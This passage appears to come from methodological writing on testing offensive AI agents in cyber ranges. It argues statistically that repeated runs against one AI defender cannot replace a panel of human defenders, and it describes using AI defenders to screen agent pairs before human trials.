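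Repeated engagements with one AI defender can't replace a panel of human defenders, because repetition doesn't average out the effects specific to that defender's pairing with each agent. Suppose, generously, that an AI defender is as typical of human defenders as a randomly chosen person would be. If it meets each agent 100 times, the variance of the gap is 0.02 + 0.18 ÷ 100, which gives a standard error of 0.15. Ten people who meet each agent once give a standard error of 0.14, so 200 engagements with one AI defender are slightly less informative than 20 with people. Using several different models would help, but they may share habits that people don't have.

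A prompt may also fail to produce the intended style. A model told to hunt could still open the alert queue, or search so many logs at once that it doesn't behave like a human hunter. Testers can check for this with the same indicators they use for people, but counting the model's searches cannot show whether it notices and misses the same things as a human hunter. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* leaves open whether prompting alone can make an attacking agent evade detection realistically, and it is equally doubtful that prompting alone can produce a realistic defender.

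Researchers who have used both human and automated defenders don't treat them as interchangeable. Alongside their 40-round game with people, Aref and colleagues ran a long series of automated games, using eight pairings of attacking and defending programs on maps of two to ten points. They state that this series is no substitute for the human sessions. On the Swedish range, the attacker setting that did more damage against the automated defenders was not the one that did more damage against the five people, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

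AI defenders are most useful before the human trial. They can expose faults in the range, show how much an agent's results vary between runs, and screen many agents for pairs whose ranking seems to reverse between defender styles. If a tester has 20 agents, which form 190 pairs, and picks the pair with the largest crossover against AI defenders, that crossover will look larger than it is because the tester selected it for its size. New engagements with human defenders avoid this bias, and the tester can concentrate on one pair instead of 190.

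The tester can then use the human results to judge how far to trust the AI defenders. If human defenders produce a 40-point interaction with a standard error of 14 and AI defenders produce one of 35, the difference is well within the standard error, and the tester has some reason to use AI defenders for similar agents on similar networks. If the AI defenders produce no interaction, the difference is nearly three standard errors, and their ranking should not replace the human one. One pair of agents is weak evidence for either conclusion, so a tester who plans to rely on AI defenders for later rankings should repeat the comparison with several pairs, including some that did not cross over in the screening.
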